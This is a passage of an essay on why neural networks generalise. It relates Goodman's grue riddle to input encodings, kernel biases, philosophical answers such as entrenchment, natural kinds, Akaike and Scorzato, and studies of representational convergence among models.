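The theorem also shows when the choice of encoding has little effect on the bound. A researcher who wants to try 1,024 different codes can reserve 10 bits of every description to say which one it uses. For a function of 10,000 bits, this raises the limit on the error from 26.33% to 26.35%. The bound is therefore as insensitive to ordinary re-encodings as Kolmogorov complexity is, and like Kolmogorov complexity, it doesn't show which functions a network is likely to learn. "Odd" has a short description in Gray code, so the theorem would give a good guarantee on the error of a network that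 found it, but it doesn't imply that a network is likely to find it.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several explanations for why simple functions fit real data. One is that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. The success of machine learning may be evidence for this claim, but the claim was supposed to explain that success. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A more modest approach is to study one domain at a time, for example by identifying the statistical regularities in photographs that suit deep networks. Any of these explanations must also account for why the data are simple in one particular language.

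## Giving reasons for one encoding over another

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked why people expect some patterns to continue and not others. As an example, he invented the word *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. No object has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Because t has not arrived, every one has also been grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims disagree about every emerald first seen after t.

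David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities can't prove anything about the future. Goodman accepted that, and in his *new riddle of induction* he asked why we treat one regularity as a reasonable guess and another as absurd when neither is guaranteed to hold.

The obvious answer is that grue is more complicated because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied by defining a second word, *bleen*, for objects that are blue if observed before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define our words in terms of theirs:

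- Green means grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise.
- Blue means bleen if observed before t, and grue otherwise.

For that person, green is the word that mentions time, and its definition is exactly as long as our definition of grue.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne tried to justify preferring green to grue by pointing out that we can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but can't see that it is grue. This is true of human eyes, but it makes human vision the starting encoding, and the riddle is how to justify that choice. The philosopher John Norton objects that the symmetry is perfect only if we rewrite all of science in the new terms, including wavelengths, pigments and eyes. The two descriptions may then be the same theory in different notation, with no disagreement left to resolve.

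### Grue as a re-encoding of two bits

Let the colour bit be 0 for green and 1 for blue, and let the time bit be 0 before t and 1 after it. If the grue bit is 0 for grue and 1 for bleen, then

grue = colour XOR time, and colour = grue XOR time

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Goodman's symmetry is the fact that the same operation converts in both directions. The re-encoding is also a familiar one, because going from (time, colour) to (time, grue) is the same as going from binary to Gray code on two bits.

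To turn the riddle into a learning task, suppose a network has to tell emeralds from sapphires. All its training examples come from before t, when the emeralds are green and the sapphires are blue. Two rules fit these examples perfectly. The green rule is that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, and the grue rule is that emeralds are grue and sapphires are bleen.

| Stone | (colour, time) | (grue, time) | One-hot | Training label | Green rule | Grue rule |
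|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, early | 00 | 00 | 1000 | Emerald | Emerald | Emerald |
| Blue, early | 10 | 10 | 0100 | Sapphire | Sapphire | Sapphire |
| Green, late | 01 | 11 | 0010 | None | Emerald | Sapphire |
| Blue, late | 11 | 01 | 0001 | None | Sapphire | Emerald |

With one-hot inputs, swapping the last two coordinates exchanges the two late stones and leaves the training examples unchanged. Reordering coordinates is a symmetry of an ordinary fully connected network, so the theorem of Brugiapaglia and colleagues applies. On average, the network must therefore give both late stones the same rating and cannot prefer green to grue.

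The theorem doesn't apply to the two-bit encodings. With bits written as 1 and −1, the two training inputs point in different directions, so any rotation or reflection that fixes both also fixes the whole plane and can't swap the late stones. The learner's prediction then depends on its bias. One example is the bias of the kernel used earlier, which gives inputs that differ in d coordinates a similarity of 2^(−d). In the (colour, time) encoding, the training stones have similarity ½. With emeralds labelled 1 and sapphires −1, an exact fit gives the emerald a weight of 2 and the sapphire a weight of −2. The late green stone has similarity ½ to the emerald and ¼ to the sapphire, so its predicted label is 2 × ½ − 2 × ¼ = 0.5.

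| Input | Late green stone | Late blue stone | Rule extended | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | Neither | Theorem |
| (colour, time) | 0.5 | −0.5 | Green | The kernel's bias |
| (grue, time) | −0.5 | 0.5 | Grue | The kernel's bias |

A learner with a different inductive bias can generalise by the grue rule even when its inputs are colour and time. In ±1 form, the late green stone is (1, −1), the opposite of the early blue stone, (−1, 1). A network with tanh units and no bias terms always gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so if it has learned to classify the early blue stone as a sapphire, it must classify the late green stone as an emerald. If squaring replaces tanh while the inputs and training examples stay the same, opposite inputs get the same output. The network must then classify the late green stone as a sapphire, which is the grue rule.

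A network that receives only the colour bit can't represent the grue rule. This is probably one reason image classifiers don't learn anything like grue, since they usually receive photographs without a date. But leaving out the date is also a choice of encoding, and it discards information.

Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that the riddle affects every account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, although it is sometimes treated as a problem only for formal theories. His reason is that the evidence alone does not contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others. In the one-hot network, for example, the evidence consists of four cells, two of them labelled, and nothing in it connects either late cell to one label more than the other. Any preference must come from elsewhere, and philosophers have proposed several sources.

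### Past use, evolved similarity and natural properties

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People have made many successful predictions with the word "green" and none with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched and is the one to use in new predictions. For networks, this would mean measuring complexity with the input encodings that researchers have long used, such as binary digits or red, green and blue pixel values.

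The main objection to entrenchment is that it reflects people's habits, and an old habit can be a bad one. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, adds that it is unclear how to measure it. Someone could repeat a home experiment thousands of times a day, while an experiment at CERN might take twenty years to prepare, and entrenchment gives no rule for weighing one against the other. It would also favour an old theory patched with many special corrections over a simple new one, which is the opposite of what scientists do.

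Willard Van Orman Quine appealed to evolution instead. Two green emeralds seem more alike to us than a green one and a blue one, even when the second pair are both grue. Quine suggested that natural selection favoured animals whose innate sense of similarity led to good predictions. The groups that this sense picks out, or *natural kinds*, would then be reasonable to project.

This explains well why nobody thinks in terms of grue, but it is a poor justification. Natural selection has only tested predictions about times before t. An animal whose sense of similarity was going to switch at t would have predicted just as well so far and, other things being equal, left as many descendants. It would need a built-in clock, which might take extra resources, but that is an argument about resources rather than accuracy. Evolution also can't explain how people refine their sense of similarity when they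 study something new, such as quarks. Quine's idea of similarity, on which two things are more alike if they belong to more of the same kinds, works only if most sets of things aren't kinds. If every set counts as a kind, all pairs are equally similar, by Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem.

Researchers also select encodings when they keep the ones that do well on benchmarks. This selection has the same limit, because benchmarks test an encoding only on the kinds of task that people have already thought to include.

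David Lewis proposed in the 1980s that the distinction is a feature of the world. On his view, a few properties are perfectly natural, perhaps the mass and charge of particles, and any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of these. Grue would then be objectively less natural than green, whatever words anyone uses.

It is hard to find out which properties are natural. Scorzato makes this objection to natural kinds in general. It is hard to say why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except that it appears in our best theories, and if that is the test, we can't use naturalness to decide which theories to prefer. Lewis's measure would also be hard to use on real encodings. A definition of "green" in terms of particles and fields would be enormous, and the definition of "grue" would be one clause longer.

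### What translation costs

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2011 that computational complexity theory gives a useful insight into the grue riddle without solving it. He separates how quickly descriptions grow with the size of a learning problem from the constant factors that depend on vocabulary. Suppose each input has n bits and κ(n) is the number of bits needed to specify any hypothesis in some class. A language with grue and bleen but no green and blue might make κ(n) ten times larger, because every mention of green takes a long phrase. If the language allows new definitions, defining green once adds only a fixed number of bits. Neither increase turns polynomial growth into exponential growth. Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect" that matters less and less as problems get larger.

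His comparison is with a programming language that has no multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. Programmers stuck with it would look for a way to recover multiplication, and one line is enough if they can also add, subtract and halve:

xy = [F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y] / 2

After that they could forget about F.

Aaronson notes an exception for languages that differ in what they can express. Descriptions can be exponentially longer in a language that lets formulas nest only two levels deep than in one that allows any depth. Parity is a standard example, since an OR of ANDs needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms to compute the parity of n bits, while a chain of XORs needs n − 1 operations.

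Learners can differ in the same way. With the kernel 2^(−d), the squared norm of "odd" on n-bit inputs is 3ⁿ⁻¹ times larger in Gray code than in binary, which is 9 times larger for three bits and about 14 million times larger for sixteen. The effect of re-encoding grows with n for this kernel, whereas for programs it matters only when n is small.

Predicting the colour of the next emerald is also a small problem, so the constants could decide it, and Aaronson grants that vocabulary could matter there. The remaining puzzle is why grue goes "against the grain of the world" and green doesn't, which he thinks is more about the world than about human concepts. He seems right to me about where the answer must lie, but this doesn't answer the question.

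### Counting adjustable parameters

Scientists who fit curves to data face a version of the riddle whenever several curves pass through the same points. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober proposed in 1994 to prefer families of curves with few adjustable parameters. A straight line has two, its slope and its intercept, and a parabola has three. They relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a family will predict new data:

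estimated accuracy = log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. The subtraction corrects for overfitting, since a more flexible family fits more of the noise.

DeVito (1997), in *A Gruesome Problem for the Curve-Fitting Solution*, objects that this method fails on the problem it is supposed to solve. It can choose between hypotheses only after someone has chosen a way of conceptualising the world, a choice DeVito calls the "world-fitting problem". Describing the hypotheses differently might change the number of parameters. Forster replied in 1999 that "number of adjustable parameters" is a loose name for a quantity in Akaike's theorem that does not depend on language.

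Forster is right about the quantity k. It is the number of independent ways in which a family's predictions can vary, which is two for straight lines however anyone writes them. Interleaving the digits of two numbers packs them into one, so that 0.13 and 0.25 become 0.1235, and a straight line can then be written with a single parameter. But Akaike's theorem assumes that the fit varies smoothly with the parameters, and it doesn't vary smoothly with the packed number. Re-encoding the data doesn't change k either. Straight lines in r = x² are the curves a + bx², which still have two parameters.

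DeVito is right that this doesn't settle the riddle. Neither "all emeralds are green" nor "all emeralds are grue" has an adjustable parameter, and they fit the observations equally well, so they get the same score. We could put grue in the family "green until time θ, then blue", with θ adjustable, and penalize it for one parameter. A grue speaker could just as well put green in the family "grue until time θ, then bleen", which contains green at θ = t, and penalize green instead. Both would be using Akaike's theorem correctly. As with VC dimension, a family's measure doesn't depend on the encoding, but someone still has to choose the families.

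### Convex regions and direct measurements

Peter Gärdenfors suggested in 1990 that natural properties are convex regions of a *conceptual space*, whose axes are qualities such as hue, brightness and time. A region is convex if every point between any two of its points also belongs to it. If hue runs from 0 for pure green to 1 for pure blue, with the boundary at 0.5, then a stone of hue 0.2 first seen a year before t is grue, and so is a stone of hue 0.6 first seen three years after t. A stone halfway between them has a hue of 0.4, which is green, and is first seen a year after t, so it is bleen. Grue is therefore not convex in this space, while green is.

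But convexity depends on the axes. If we reverse the hue axis for all times after t, grue becomes convex and green stops being convex. A linear classifier also depends on the axes, because it always divides its inputs into two convex regions. Given colour and time, it can compute green but not grue, and the reverse is true if grue replaces colour as an input. To use Gärdenfors's criterion, we therefore need a reason to prefer one space over another.

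Scorzato looks for that reason in measurement. He starts with a trick that makes it useless to count a theory's assumptions. If a theory has the laws A = 0 and B = 0, we can define Ξ = A² + B² and write the whole theory as the single short law Ξ = 0. Logic alone can't rule this out, since the two versions are equivalent. Scorzato therefore requires a theory to also list the quantities it assumes to be directly measurable. In his account, a single direct measurement always gives a central value with a convex region of error around it, so a thermometer can read 20 ± 1 degrees but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

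Grue fails this condition near t:

1. Someone finds a new stone at about time t and measures its colour, using a clock that is accurate to within a minute. In terms of colour and time, the result is one box, green and within a minute of t.
2. In terms of grue and time, the box splits in two, because the stone is grue if it was before t and bleen if it was after.
3. A single box large enough to cover both pieces would also allow a blue stone, which the measurement has ruled out. A box around only one piece would claim more precision than the clock has.
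4. An instrument that measured grue directly, with the same precision, would have to detect some new physical quantity. A theory that relied on it would need extra assumptions.

Scorzato then defines the *epistemic complexity* of a theory M as

C(M) = the smallest length of the assumptions of M′, over all M′ equivalent to M

Equivalent theories must be logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. Kolmogorov complexity has no measurement condition, which is why it needs a fixed language. The formulation Ξ = 0 usually fails this condition, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with a convex error. Convexity alone is not enough for Scorzato. It would be too strict, because physics uses concepts that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark. It would also be too lenient, because a crude law with a long list of exceptions can be written using only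 convex properties.

This is the most specific of the proposed answers, and it is based on a real difference between green and grue. Defending grue now requires proposing new physics, which is much harder than inventing a word. But the definition may still depend partly on language. The law y = G(x) is short in any language with a symbol for G, however irregular G is, and both x and y can be measurable with convex errors. Scorzato counts mathematical assumptions as part of a theory, so defining G would add to its length, but how much it adds depends on which functions are basic in the language.

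Scorzato's aim is also limited to describing how scientists choose theories. He doesn't try to explain why simple theories predict well, and says that asking for a guarantee of future success would bring back Hume's problem. Explaining why networks generalise takes more than such a description. The criterion also doesn't distinguish between the photograph encodings that Zilly and colleagues compared. The cosine transform of an image is an invertible linear map of its pixels, so it keeps convex regions convex, yet the networks did much worse with the transformed images.

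### Whether separately trained networks agree

Another approach is to look at the encodings that networks learn. If networks with different designs and training data all learned similar features, those features might be the encoding that best fits the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They name the hypothesis after Plato's theory that an ideal reality lies behind what we perceive.

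Huh and colleagues' main measure is *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each item, they list the k items with the most similar features in one network, do the same for another network, and calculate the share of items that appear in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks were more alike. The researchers also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

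The highest score between vision and language was 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, two unrelated sets of features would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. So 0.16 is far above chance, but it means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours match on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

**A quantity that re-encoding cannot change.** Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for convergence. Suppose the world is a series of events, and each kind of sensor gives every event its own distinct code. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. With enough data and successful training, under mild conditions, the inner product of two observations' features approaches a constant plus their *pointwise mutual information*:

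PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If a and b each make up a quarter of all observations and an eighth of all pairs are a followed by b, then the pair is twice as common as it would be by chance, and the PMI is 1 bit. A lossless re-encoding renames a and b but doesn't change how often they occur together. Cameras, microphones and text would therefore all give the same inner products.

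This avoids the counting argument, under which only label balance distinguishes single functions, because it uses how often inputs occur together as well as how a function labels them. But it requires every kind of observation to carry the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total eclipse. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought the language models closer to the vision models.

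The argument can't help with grue either. Before t, no late stones have co-occurred with anything, so their PMI with other observations is undefined. How a network extends its features to them therefore depends on its encoding and its bias.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Several similarity measures give higher scores to features with more dimensions, even when the features are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

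To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one network so that pictures no longer match their captions, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times to find what scores arise by chance. They set the zero point near the top of that range and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement is still 1. They check how closely each score tracks the language model's ability on 204 pairs of vision and language models.

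| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape of the features | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Networks' representations are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

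*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the others are global and use them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all n items into one network using the n − 1 links with the smallest total length, then counts how many links two models share. By this measure, better models do agree more, even after correction.

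They then gave shared links less credit when the two models disagreed about their length:

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

D₁ and D₂ are the rescaled distances, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 1, a link twice as long in one model as in the other still gets half credit. At τ = 0.01, a difference of just 1% reduces the credit to 0.37. As the test became stricter, agreement fell and the trend towards more agreement in better models flattened, both locally and globally. So the models agree on much of what is related to what, but much less on the geometry.

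That is a serious limitation for measuring complexity, because a kernel norm or a linear probe trained by gradient descent depends on distances and scale. A task can therefore get different scores on two networks with the same neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that researchers don't agree on what the features are converging to.

At least some models seem to share more of their geometry than the vision and language comparisons suggest. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes work by Jha and others, who translated features from one model's space into another's without any paired examples. That should be impossible if the two spaces had only a few neighbours in common.

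### What agreement could show

Even if the networks agreed perfectly, they might agree because they have found structure in the world or because they have similar data, designs and inputs. Agreement between vision and language networks is less likely to come only from a shared input format, since pixels and words are very different. But people took the photographs, wrote the text and chose which captions to put with which pictures, so their choices might explain some of the agreement.

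Colour is a good example because Goodman's own example used green. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs, and separately from the features of language models trained on text. Both estimates roughly matched the way people perceive colour. This could mean that human vision, photographs and text all reflect the same structure in the world. But the three sources are not independent, because cameras are designed for human eyes and people write about colours as they see them.

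The human contribution is easier to see with number tokens. Base ten comes from the way people write numbers, but a researcher who saw only that all the language models studied by Fu and colleagues shared the same repeating patterns might conclude that it is built into arithmetic.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence: fewer features work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better at finding the best solution, and networks are biased towards simple solutions. The third cause makes it circular to use convergence as a reason for preferring an encoding. Networks biased towards what is simple in their inputs will tend to converge if their inputs are alike, whether or not those inputs describe the world well. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like performance, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others.

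Agreement among learners can prove little, as the emerald example shows. If a thousand learners with the bias of the kernel 2^(−d) received early stones in the (grue, time) encoding, they would all expect late emeralds to be blue. Given colour and time instead, they would all expect late emeralds to be green.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection, that similar internal structure isn't enough to show what the networks represent, and cites the *disjunction problem*. If a feature responds to horses and also to cows seen at dusk, it could represent "horse" and be wrong about the cows, or represent "horse or cow at dusk" and always be right. Grue is also a disjunction, "green and early or blue and late". A feature that has only ever responded to early green stones could represent either green or grue, and finding the same feature in a second network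 would not show which.

A better test would give networks different non-linear encodings of the same data and check whether their features still converged. Charton and Narayanan came close with their experiments on 56 number bases, although they compared answers instead of features. Their networks learned in the same order across bases, which suggests that a task's structure can sometimes matter more than the encoding, though few tasks have a number base built into them as that one did.
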